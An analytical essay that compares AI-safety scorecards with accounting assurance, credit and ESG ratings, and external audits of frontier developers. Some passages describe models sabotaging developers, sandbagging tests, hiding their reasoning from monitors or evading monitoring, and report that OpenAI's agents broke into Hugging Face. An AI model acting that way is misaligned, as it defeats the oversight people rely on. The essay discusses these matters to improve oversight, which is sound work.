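This method is more transparent than the index. Every practice counts equally, and the scorers published their spreadsheet so that readers could change a score and see the effect on the total. Readers can also see how small some of the differences are. One point is worth about 1.2 percentage points, so moving a single practice from "might have met" to "met" would have brought OpenAI level with Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

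But the scorers had only the companies' replies, and a company could lose points for answering badly. Anthropic lost most of its points on the data that goes into models, apparently because it thought the government was asking about users' data rather than training data in general. It may have had good practices for training data and not mentioned them. All six companies met the practice of conducting safety research, which Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues took as a sign that the government had written it too vaguely. They called their work a rapid review and invited others to do it in more detail.

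The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models launched in October 2023 and updated in May 2024, requires even less of its scorers. It scores only disclosure, so they have to establish whether a developer has published a piece of information, but not whether the information reflects well on the developer. The Future of Life Institute lists the index among the efforts that complement its own.

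Suppose two companies publish the dates of their tests. One tested each model before staff used it, and the other tested months afterwards. A scorecard that rates only disclosure would give them the same mark. That mark would be a poor guide to which company is safer, but it would give the second company credit for admitting something embarrassing, whereas a scorecard that also rates conduct might mark it down. Disclosure is also what outsiders can observe most directly, so a company has less room to dispute the score.

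### Have scorecards changed what companies do?

The clearest effect is on disclosure. Five companies answered the institute's questions knowing that it would publish their answers, and some of what they wrote is unflattering. OpenAI said it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. Meta confirmed that it keeps its full whistleblowing policy private and described what the policy covers. The institute got this information by asking for it, though some of it might have come out anyway.

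Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey is already influencing discussions inside companies, and that more than half of them now take part, when at first there was little or no interest. Tegmark is not a neutral source, and he gave no example of a decision that the survey had changed. Participation has also been mixed, since xAI has stopped answering.

The grades show little progress. Of the eight companies that the institute graded in both Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, only Meta rose, from D to D+. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud kept the same grades, and OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell. This is weak evidence against scorecards, because the institute added two indicators on harms and a new reviewer between editions, and some companies might have fallen further without the pressure. xAI, for example, fell when the institute first counted serious incidents,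 and reviewers criticised the company over its Grok model's sexualised images of minors.

Meta is the most promising case. In April 2026 it published a new framework with broader coverage of catastrophic risks, and it rose from sixth place to fourth. A scorecard might have contributed to this. But Meta had also changed the leadership of its AI work in 2025, and the Future of Life Institute itself connects the companies' fuller frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in the US and EU. When a company faces both a fine and a bad grade, readers can't tell from its published documents which one led it to improve.

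The same difficulty applies to the 2023 exercise. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues found that only Anthropic had published a policy for scaling up its models responsibly, and called for the others to do so. The other five have since published frameworks, but it is unclear how much the scorecard contributed. OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already working on theirs when the scorers marked them down, and the Seoul commitments followed seven months later. To isolate a scorecard's effect, one would want similar companies that nobody graded for comparison, but raters choose the most prominent developers, whom governments and journalists also watch.

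There is better evidence that the pressure has limits. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development on their own if their models became too dangerous, and the institute was grading all four for much of that period. It recommends that Anthropic and Google DeepMind restore these commitments. The institute's website lists its recommendations as ways to improve future scores "with relatively modest effort". That description fits publishing a whistleblowing policy, but promising to stop while competitors carry on could hurt a company far more than a low grade does.

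The people behind the index seem to agree. In Krishan's *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026), Sabina Nong, who led the institute's evidence-gathering, calls corporate self-governance inadequate and expects companies to take back more of their promises. Tegmark argues in the same article that only binding standards for everyone can work. If they are right, companies are more likely to respond to scorecards by answering questions and publishing policies than by accepting a serious competitive disadvantage.

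### Mistral's objection

Mistral, which the institute graded for the first time in 2026, came last and disputed the method. It releases many of its models with open weights, which anyone can download and modify. According to Boursorama's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*, the company complained that the criteria suit closed models and penalise open ones. Its customers decide how to adapt and deploy a model and can build the safety controls they need. Mistral also told Axios that it is risky for a few companies to decide privately what is safe for everyone, and that independently scrutinised open models are a check on this.

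Tegmark replied that the institute had contacted Mistral many times and that Mistral, unlike most of the companies, had not answered the questionnaire. He said he had expected more from a European company. His reply explains why reviewers had little information about Mistral, but it doesn't address whether the criteria are fair to open models.

He and Nong came closer to an answer when they warned Krishan not to read the ranking as a win for closed models over open ones. xAI's models are closed and DeepSeek's are open, yet both companies failed with similar scores. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also publish many open models, and both finished above xAI.

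Mistral has a point about some of the indicators. One is whether a company stops users from retraining a model to remove its safeguards, which a company has little control over once users have downloaded the model. Meta ran into the same problem in 2023, when it lost most of its points on securing its models and preventing misuse. The UK government had itself acknowledged that developers of open models cannot use many of the methods for preventing misuse.

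Most of the indicators have nothing to do with openness, though. Mistral could publish a safety framework, as it promised to do at Seoul, or a whistleblowing policy, without changing how it releases models. The indicator on retraining belongs to Current Harms, where Mistral has an F. A C there would have raised its overall score by at most a third of a point, to about 0.67, which is still an F.

The stronger part of the objection is that outsiders can test an open model for as long as they like without the developer's permission, so they rely less on the developer's claims about how the model behaves. The index gives limited credit for this, mainly through an indicator on support for outside researchers that includes access to models.

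## The case for an opinion that states its limits

An F in the AI Safety Index can reflect either dangerous practices or a developer's failure to disclose information. A rater could avoid this confusion by stating with its opinion what it saw, what it did not check and what the opinion therefore leaves out. Readers could then trust an opinion based on test logs more than one based on a questionnaire.

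Finance and sustainability both offer precedents. Investors have used graded opinions for more than a century without expecting the grader to audit anyone. Credit analysts don't count a borrower's cash, and green bond reviewers don't inspect the wind farm a bond will fund, but both have read many similar documents and know better than most readers where the weak points tend to be. That expertise alone can make an opinion worth having, provided readers know how little was checked.

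Grading the published text leaves out material that a developer would never publish, such as a list of its security weaknesses. A reviewer who signs a confidentiality agreement can read that material and still give the public a conclusion. Such a review should take less time than an audit. But readers can't see the evidence, so they depend on the reviewer to describe it accurately.

### How accountants match conclusions to evidence

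Accountants have detailed rules for explaining how much evidence supports an opinion, many of them set by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) covers subjects other than past financial results, which could include AI testing. Suppose a developer states that last year it tested every new model for dangerous capabilities before its own staff began using it, and hires an accountant to examine the statement.

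To give reasonable assurance, the accountant must reduce the risk of endorsing a materially false statement to an acceptably low level. That might mean taking each model's date of first use directly from the company's systems, comparing it with the test logs, and interviewing the people who ran the tests. The accountant can then give a positive conclusion that the statement is correct in all material respects.

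Limited assurance takes less work and leaves a higher risk of error. The accountant might look at the logs for two models and ask managers about the rest. The accountant then words the conclusion negatively, saying that, based on the work done, nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the statement is materially wrong. The IAASB sets no percentage for either level, but limited assurance must still raise readers' confidence by a "clearly more than inconsequential" amount. In the report, the accountant must also summarise the work and warn readers that limited assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance.

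Accountants also offer agreed-upon procedures, which give no assurance. Under IAASB's *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020), the client and the accountant agree on a list of checks, and the accountant carries them out and reports the facts. One check might be to compare the date of each model's test report with the date staff first used the model. The accountant might find that the report came before first use for four models and nine days after it for a fifth. The accountant can't call the company's testing adequate, because the standard excludes opinions and conclusions, so readers have to draw their own conclusions.

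The weak point is the choice of checks, since a developer could try to leave out the awkward ones. An accountant has to refuse the work if they know that the checks are inappropriate for their purpose, but they may not know enough about AI to notice. The accountant doesn't always have to be independent of the client either. The terms of the engagement only have to specify whether independence rules apply.

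In a compilation, the accountant helps management present its own information properly. The International Federation of Accountants' *International Standard on Related Services 4410* does not require the accountant to verify that the information is accurate or complete, so a compiled table of test dates could be clearly laid out even if every date is wrong.

A desk review of a developer's conduct has roughly as much evidence behind it as an accountant's compilation, because the rater takes most of what the company supplies as given. Yet the review judges quality, which an accountant could not do on that evidence. This criticism does not apply to grading the framework's wording, which requires only the document itself as evidence.

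### What accountants do when evidence is missing

An accountant who cannot get enough evidence has three options under ISAE 3000. If the gap is material but contained, such as missing logs for one model, the accountant can give a qualified conclusion, endorsing the statement "except for" that model. If the logs are missing for most models, the accountant declines to give a conclusion, which the profession calls a disclaimer. The accountant can also withdraw from the engagement, where the law allows it.

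An accountant's disclaimer replaces the conclusion, whereas a disclaimer from a rating agency or scorecard usually leaves the grade in place and adds a warning. For example, some of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had little information about governance at Mistral and DeepSeek, and the institute's index gave both companies an F in that category, where an accountant would have reported no conclusion.

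Accountants treat the company's own word as one piece of evidence among several. They must ask for a written statement that the company has handed over everything relevant. When they rely on such statements for important points, they must consider whether the people making them would know the truth and whether other evidence agrees. If two sources conflict, they must do more work to resolve the difference. They must also consider contradictory evidence, even if most of the evidence supports the company.

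The standard's guidance also allows separate conclusions on separate parts of a subject, at different levels of assurance. An opinion on a safety framework could give reasonable assurance that the company has a testing schedule, limited assurance that it kept to the schedule, and no conclusion on whether the schedule keeps risk low. Readers would learn more from this than from a single letter grade, but it would be harder to summarize in a headline.

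Any such opinion also has to state the period it covers. Technology companies often reassure business customers with a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant reports on controls over matters such as security and privacy. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on a particular date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year. Suppose a developer's system blocks staff from using a model until someone has recorded its test results. For a Type 1 report, the accountant would examine how the block was set up on 1 March. For a Type 2 report, the accountant would also check that the block had worked for a sample of the year's models.

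A framework's text is not enough for even a Type 1 conclusion, because someone would still have to see that the block is in place. Any opinion would also soon be out of date, because developers often revise their frameworks and ISAE 3000 does not require the accountant to do further work after the date of the report.

Reviewers who aren't accountants can also use ISAE 3000 if they follow ethical and quality-control rules at least as demanding as those for accountants. An AI testing organisation could in principle adopt both the scale and the wording.

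### Four ratings made from documents

A credit rating grades a borrower's ability to repay its debts, and the borrower usually pays for it. Analysts work from the borrower's accounts, its forecasts and meetings with its managers, and they may see confidential plans. Most agencies use a letter scale from AAA down to D, for default, and anything below BBB- is speculative, or "junk". The agencies warn that a rating is an opinion, not a recommendation to buy or sell, and that they do not audit the information they receive.

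Kroll Bond Rating Agency gave Anthropic a credit rating of BB+ in 2026, one notch below investment grade, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears* (2026). The rating concerns only debt repayment, so a developer with dangerous models and plenty of cash could earn a better one.

Second-party opinions on green bonds are the closest match to a rating of a safety framework. A company that wants to borrow for environmental projects writes a green bond framework that explains what the money may fund, how the company will choose projects and what it will report. It then pays a reviewer to judge whether the framework meets a set of principles, usually the Green Bond Principles of the International Capital Market Association. Some reviewers say only whether the framework aligns with the principles. Others also grade it, for example on the Shades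 of Green scale, where dark green is better than light green. Reviewers rely heavily on the company's documents and answers, and generally disclaim responsibility for the accuracy of that information.

Green bond frameworks and AI safety frameworks are both promises a company makes about its future conduct. A green bond reviewer usually gives an opinion before the company has spent any of the money raised, so there is no conduct to check yet. But an AI developer has usually been training and testing models for years by the time anyone reviews its framework, so a reviewer who looks only at the document ignores conduct that has already happened.

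The European Union has tightened the rules for one class of these opinions. Since December 2024, a company that sells a bond as a "European Green Bond" has had to get a review before it issues the bond and, once it has allocated the money, a second review of how it did so. Reviewers must register with the European Securities and Markets Authority, which supervises them and can hold them to account. They may still work from information from the issuer, so neither review is necessarily an audit. These rules don't apply to green bonds sold without the EU label.

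EcoVadis rates suppliers for the large companies that buy from them. The supplier normally pays a subscription, fills in a questionnaire suited to its size and industry, and uploads documents to support its answers. Analysts read the documents and consider outside reports, such as news coverage. They give a score from 0 to 100, and the best performers receive medals, from bronze to platinum. EcoVadis cautions that the score reflects the information available at the time. Requiring documents makes it harder to invent an answer, but a copy of a factory's safety policy doesn't prove that the factory follows it.

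CDP, a nonprofit, scores companies on what they disclose about their effects on the environment. Investors and large customers ask companies to respond, most of the companies pay a fee to do so, and CDP also receives grants and membership fees. Scores run from A to D-, and companies that are asked for information but don't provide enough get an F, which CDP says doesn't mean they have failed at environmental stewardship. CDP bases scores on the company's response and doesn't verify the answers itself, but it gives credit for emissions figures that an independent party has verified. A desk-based rater can therefore use assurance from others.

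| Product | Evidence | Who usually pays | Form of the result | Main warning to readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | Enough to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low | The client | Positive conclusion | Any significant inherent limitations of the measurement |
| Limited assurance | Less, but still meaningful | The client | "Nothing has come to our attention" | Assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance |
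| Agreed-upon procedures | Results of the agreed checks | The client | Factual findings only | The report may not suit another purpose |
| Compilation | Management's information, with no duty to verify it | The client | Organised information, with no conclusion | The accountant gives no assurance |
| Credit rating | Accounts, forecasts and meetings | The borrower | AAA to D | An opinion, made without an audit |
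| Second-party opinion | The issuer's framework and answers | The issuer | Aligned or not, sometimes with a grade | The issuer is responsible for the information |
| EcoVadis rating | Questionnaire, documents and outside reports | The supplier | 0 to 100, with medals | Reflects information available at the time |
| CDP score | The company's response | The company, partly | A to D-, or F for insufficient information | Covers only what the company disclosed |

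In all four desk-based products, the rated party pays at least part of the cost, which creates a conflict of interest. A shared weakness that is easier to fix is that their grades measure how good the company or its document appears to be, but not how sure the rater is. The accountants' levels measure the strength of the evidence, so a company can receive reasonable assurance on a statement even if its practices are poor. A useful opinion on a safety framework would need both scales, which can fit on one line. For example, "B for testing before internal use, from the company's answers alone" is a very different result from "B, from dated logs for every model".

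### METR's reviews of Anthropic and OpenAI

METR has come closest to giving this kind of opinion on an AI developer, although it gave no grades. In October 2025 it published a review of a pilot report in which Anthropic assessed whether its models might sabotage people's work in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible, though not with every argument for it. METR said it had read the report without redactions, so readers knew that its view took account of passages they could not see.

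This resembles what ISAE 3000 calls an attestation engagement, in which the company makes a claim and an outsider examines it. The advantage is that the company must set out its whole argument, so a reviewer can object to a particular step. But the company also chooses what to argue and which evidence to include, so the reviewer has to think of what is missing.

METR's August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 was closer to a direct engagement, in which the outsider makes the assessment. METR ran its own tests and concluded that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research, operating independently of human control or sabotaging its developer. Some of the reasoning depended on facts about the model's training that no outside test could establish. For example, a model's written reasoning is better evidence of its intentions if the developer has not trained that reasoning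 to look harmless, which only the developer knows. OpenAI supplied such information in an assurance checklist, and METR relied on it.

METR disclosed this reliance, as well as the fact that it had worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report before publication. Unlike readers of an unexplained letter grade, readers of the report can therefore see that its conclusion depends on OpenAI's answers being true and that OpenAI could have blocked a version it disliked.

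The checklist answers served the same purpose as the written statements that accountants collect from their clients. An accountant would ask what else supported each answer. If an important answer had no other support, the accountant would have to qualify the conclusion or decline to give one. METR's explicit statement that it relied on the answers is a kind of qualification, but readers have to work out for themselves how much of the conclusion would still hold if an answer were false.

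Neither report is an opinion on a safety framework, so a reader could accept both and still not know whether Anthropic or OpenAI had done everything it promised. But they show that developers will sometimes give an outside reviewer information they withhold from the public, and that the reviewer can tell readers the conditions of that access. METR's later Frontier Risk Report extended the practice to four companies.

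### The "high risk" label on Anthropic

In November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, the trade publication ESG Dive ran Johnson's *Anthropic labeled ‘high risk’ as investors’ concerns rise pre-IPO* (2026). Someone who saw only that headline might reasonably have thought an outside body had judged Anthropic's AI dangerous.

The rater was Morningstar Sustainalytics, which assesses environmental, social and governance (ESG) risks for investors. Sustainalytics' *Information Center for Issuers* (2025) lists five risk categories, from negligible to severe, with "High" covering scores from 30 to just under 40. A "High" rating means the company's enterprise value has a high risk of material financial effects from ESG factors, so harm to the public affects the rating insofar as it might cost the company money.

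Sustainalytics estimates how exposed a company is to each risk and how much of that exposure it manages. Some of the exposure may be impossible to manage, because of human error, for instance, or the nature of the product. Suppose a company has 10 points of exposure on one issue, 80% of it is manageable, and the company earns a management score of 50 out of 100:

10 − (10 × 0.8 × 0.5) = 6

The 6 points of unmanaged risk then go into the total. With a perfect management score, the company would still have 2 points. Sustainalytics' *Methodology Abstract ESG Risk Ratings* (2024) adds corporate governance and any unexpected issues to the risks typical of the industry. A high total can therefore come from a risky line of business, poor management or both.

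The evidence for the management score comes largely from the company. Analysts look for policies, programmes to carry them out, figures on whether the programmes met their targets, and controversies. Companies can check a draft for factual errors and send documents to support their corrections. Sustainalytics selects the companies it rates mainly from stock and bond indices, and a company must pay for a licence to use its rating commercially.

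*Sustainalytics*, an article on Morningstar's website (Lupu, 2026), attributes Anthropic's rating mainly to product governance, data privacy and cybersecurity, and business ethics. The business ethics concern is that Anthropic depends on companies that compete with it. Morningstar estimated that nearly $500 billion of Anthropic's $819 billion in commitments to buy computing power involved suppliers with AI ambitions of their own, such as Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft. Some of Anthropic's competitors are also its investors.

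The assessment lists Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as a safeguard, along with a board committee on safety and risk and a certificate under ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI. Lupu takes these as signs that the company has a formal system for managing AI risks. She does not assess whether the policy's thresholds are sensible or whether the company follows them. She adds that investors need evidence that controls work, beyond statements of intent. An earlier report from the same firm, Sustainalytics' *Artificial Intelligence and the Real Test of Trust* (2026), examined how Anthropic and OpenAI handled two real incidents, but again to help investors compare the companies.

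The "High" rating may also partly reflect a lack of disclosure. Lupu found that Anthropic disclosed a good deal about safety, privacy and cybersecurity but less about conflicts of interest, intellectual property and compliance. A company with excellent but undisclosed controls in the last three areas would have had trouble getting credit for them.

In 2026, Anthropic had a C+ from the Future of Life Institute, a BB+ from Kroll and a "High" from Sustainalytics, and the three raters did not disagree, because they were answering different questions. Letter grades can be especially misleading. In June, the ratings firm MSCI gave SpaceX a CCC, which on a credit scale would suggest a borrower close to default. Eco-Business' *SpaceX’s rock bottom ESG rating reignites debate over sustainability scores* explains that this was the lowest grade for ESG and that it came the day before SpaceX raised $75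 billion from investors. The rating set off an argument over whether such scores capture real investment risks. An opinion on a safety framework would need to name its subject in the grade itself, because many people may see only the headline.

### What could take the place of defaults

Credit ratings are the strongest precedent for trusting an opinion formed at a desk, but readers trust them for their track record as well as for the agencies' openness about their limits. The agencies publish studies of how many borrowers in each grade later defaulted, and over long periods borrowers with low grades have defaulted far more often than those with high grades. An investor who knows nothing about an agency's methods can still see from these studies that its corporate ratings help predict default.

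Even this test can come too late. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave their top grades to many mortgage securities that later defaulted. Investors could learn little from the agencies' long record of rating companies about how well they would rate a newer and more complicated product. Safety frameworks have existed for only about three years, and a rater's record in another field would be a similarly poor guide to how well it rates them.

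Catastrophes are also too rare to be used in the way that defaults are. Suppose six developers have good frameworks and a 1 in 1,000 chance each of causing a catastrophe in any year, while six others have bad frameworks and a 1 in 100 chance. (These figures are invented.) Over ten years, the chance that none of the bad six causes one is:

0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55

Even if one group were ten times as dangerous as the other, ten years of data would probably show no difference between them. A catastrophe could show that the ratings worked, but only after the harm was done.

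Raters could instead compare their grades with smaller events, such as how often a company later released a model without the promised report, missed a deadline in its own framework, or lost control of an AI system during a test. OpenAI came second in both SaferAI's ratings and the AI Safety Index. Both groups had finished collecting their evidence when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. California has since sued the company over the incident, according to Lupu. One incident proves very little about the ratings, particularly since a company with weaker models may have had fewer chances to lose control of them. A fair comparison would have to separate how dangerous a company's activities are from how well it manages them, as Sustainalytics tries to do for financial risk.

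The sustainability ratings are a weaker precedent on this point because no single event proves a CDP score or an EcoVadis medal wrong. Sustainalytics expects companies that manage ESG risks well to have higher long-term value, other things being equal, and someone could test that. But a correlation with company value would not help a reader who wants to know whether a model is safe.

### What could take the place of audited accounts

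Credit analysts also start with better information. A large borrower's annual accounts have normally been audited, so an analyst who uses them relies on the auditor as well as the borrower. The rating agency can truthfully tell readers that it did no audit, because another firm has already done one. People who cite credit ratings as proof that unaudited opinions work leave out this earlier check.

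Securities law helps too, because a company that sells shares has to disclose facts that hurt it. Investors had expected Anthropic to earn an investment-grade rating by the end of 2026. Then Anthropic disclosed total spending commitments of about $900 billion in an amended filing, and bond fund managers began to predict junk ratings from the three largest agencies, Hindustan Times reported. Although the information came from Anthropic, the company was legally required to disclose it.

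AI safety has partial substitutes for both. An ISO 42001 certificate requires an outside body to examine how a company manages AI, which is more than a desk review, but the certifier isn't asked to decide whether a model could help build a biological weapon. A SOC 2 report can establish that security controls worked, but controls that stop ordinary thieves may not stop a hostile government. Companies also give the EU's AI Office reports on their models. These carry legal weight, and an official with doubts can ask for more information. None of these gives a rater a verified record of which dangerous-capability tests a developer ran, when it ran them and what it found.

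Under agreed-upon procedures, an accountant with no knowledge of AI could list every model that a developer's staff used during the year, the day they started using it and the day its safety tests finished. The accountant could not certify the quality of the tests. Every company follows accounting standards when it counts revenue, but developers have no comparable rule for when a test has drawn out everything a model can do. A rater who began with the accountant's list could give an opinion on the quality of the tests without also having to take the developer's word that they happened on time.

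## The case for giving no grade until someone has checked

Some people would rather see no grade until an outsider with access has collected evidence such as the dates of a developer's safety tests. Much of what matters for safety is confidential, so a rater without access mostly grades what the company chose to disclose. The grade can then make the company's claims look better supported than they are.

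The AI Safety Index, for instance, lists Anthropic's framework as "substantially implemented." That entry rests on the company's own answer, but a reader could easily mistake it for the Future of Life Institute's finding. Someone who wants to check a company's claims before grading them would leave the entry blank.

This view still allows analysis of published frameworks. Anyone can confirm that a framework has no schedule for testing, so pointing that out does no harm. Its supporters object to a letter or percentage grade that readers will take as a verdict on how safely a company behaves.

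### What counts as an audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, is the most detailed plan for checking developers from the inside. They define an audit as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims", combined with an evaluation of the company's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both parts depend on deep and secure access to non-public information. For example, an auditor would verify that a developer tested a model before its staff used it, and evaluate how good the testing was.

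Brundage and colleagues think public information is too limited a basis for grading developers' safety frameworks. Outsiders seldom learn the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. The researchers expect the problem to get worse, because companies may keep their most dangerous models for internal use, publish less about risks to avoid helping criminals, and build models that deliberately underperform on tests.

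They also want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one system can be misleading about the developer. An auditor might confirm that the flagship product has good safeguards and never hear about an internal version without them. The company might give a model a new tool the week after the test. Or it might secure the service its customers use but leave the model on a poorly protected research server, where a thief could copy it. Desk reviewers are at least as likely to miss these problems, since companies write most about their most visible products.

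The plan has 48 authors, who don't all endorse every claim in it, and some also grade companies from the outside. Malcolm Murray co-wrote SaferAI's ratings, and Robert Trager was a reviewer for the AI Safety Index. The plan also says that assessments without special access have value. Someone who wants no grades before an audit therefore accepts Brundage and colleagues' diagnosis but draws a stricter conclusion than they do.

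### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each higher level, the auditor has to take less on trust. They borrow the idea from accountants, but their highest level corresponds to the kind of certainty that governments want from arms control inspections.

The levels differ partly in how much of a model the auditor can examine. With black-box access, the auditor can only send the model requests and read its responses. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings, and white-box access gives a full view.

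| Level | Time | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documentation | Gaps between documentation and practice; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
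| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access to key systems; samples of test and training logs; decision records; interviews across several departments | Sloppy or negligent practice; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; hidden training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; internal communications about safety; authority to examine any decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
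| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; inspections at short notice; several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

A level describes how sure the auditor is, so an AAL-3 audit could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible.

The difference between the two lowest levels matters to anyone who wants to know whether a developer keeps its promises. An auditor at AAL-1 takes the company's statements largely at face value. Brundage and colleagues give the example of an auditor concluding at this level that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This conclusion is about what a model can do, and an auditor could write it without knowing when the company ran its own tests.

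At AAL-2, the auditor reruns a sample of the developer's tests and reads its release checklists. In the example conclusion, the auditor reproduced the results and confirmed that the developer followed its release procedure for this model. AAL-2 is therefore the lowest level at which a reader could expect to learn whether a developer tested a model before its staff used it, and then only if the model was in the auditor's sample.

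Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, perhaps those that have recently been within three months of the best. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical in the first half of the year. AAL-3 was then very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but they thought heavy investment might make both possible in 2027. The scheme covers only closed models, so applying it to a company like Mistral would require changes.

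An audit at any level can go out of date within weeks. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to specify the model version and settings each conclusion depends on, and want the conclusion to lapse when these change materially. A letter grade has no such condition and stays on a website until the next edition.

### Where a desk review falls on the scale

SaferAI's percentages and the AI Safety Index both fall below AAL-1. Their raters had no special access to models, and neither group interviewed staff about how their companies make decisions. The institute's questionnaire does produce written statements from the company, but the institute has little else that an AAL-1 auditor would collect.

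The boundary is less clear for a reviewer who reads confidential files. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits, although METR was mostly assessing an argument that Anthropic had written. They concede that such work would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields. Anyone who wants to withhold grades until someone has checked the company's conduct should probably require AAL-2, since an AAL-1 audit may reveal little more about conduct than a good desk review.

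If raters give no grade until someone has checked, a company could escape a bad one by refusing to let anybody in. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors assume the worst if a company refuses access without adequate justification, with a fair process for settling disputes. This removes the reward for secrecy, but auditors would then be doing nearly what the Future of Life Institute's reviewers did when they gave F's to companies that told them very little.

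### Checking a company against its own framework

Not all outside assessment checks what the developer says. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include leading developers, and its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three functions. To confirm the developer's results, outsiders may rerun its tests, review their design, or follow the whole argument from test results to the decision to release. To check robustness, they try to reach the same conclusion by their own methods, which may include attacks on the safeguards. To supplement the developer's work, they contribute expertise or labour that it lacks, such as a specialist's knowledge of pathogens.

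A company could truthfully say that it used outside testers in all three cases. But an outsider who only helped with the biology has not confirmed anything, so a rater who gives credit for outside testing needs to know what the testers did. The Frontier Model Forum also notes that reviewing a test's design can't catch mistakes that appear only when somebody runs the test. A rater who only reads a framework would miss such mistakes too.

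Even thorough confirmation of test results may not show whether a company did everything it promised. In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Homewood, Williams and colleagues propose that an independent reviewer assess whether a company is complying with its own framework. They suggest a minimal, a more ambitious and a comprehensive option for each practical choice, including who should do the review, what evidence to use, how to judge compliance and how much to publish. They expect reviews to improve compliance and reassure outsiders. But reviews could also leak sensitive information, cost money and damage a company's reputation, although practices from other industries would reduce these problems.

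A compliance review is the most direct way to establish whether a company tests its models before internal use as promised, but it can't show that the promise was any good. A company could pass easily with a framework under which it "may" test its models, since almost nothing it did would break that commitment. If reviews became common and nobody graded the text, companies would have another reason to write vaguely. Readers would learn most if SaferAI or a similar organization graded how much a company promised and a reviewer reported whether the company did it.

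### OpenAI's embedded assessors

There are many degrees of access between a questionnaire and a full audit. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time. Access may also come with restrictions on publishing, as it did for METR's GPT-5 report. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), evaluators were free to publish without OpenAI's approval only if they ran their tests independently on the released model.

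In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic had promised to embed outside evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. He said the evaluators would have "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | Task | Access and terms |
|---|---|---|
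| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring systems; staff chosen by OpenAI |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; later, test its monitoring | Versions of the model from that run, with training, test and monitoring records; METR sets priorities within the agreed access |
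| Transluce | Find gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether its trained models behave as intended | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Goodfire | Analyse the internal workings of models to monitor and debug training | "Deep access", without further detail; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

(In reinforcement learning, a developer trains a model by rewarding it for success at a task.)

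Apollo's terms are the most detailed. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the four claims Apollo will assess: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developer, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports and include a list of what it couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

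The rules on contact with staff are tighter. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way, though Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property.

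Critics say these arrangements fall well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. She values those conversations because they tell outsiders what they have missed. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators before it fired him, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

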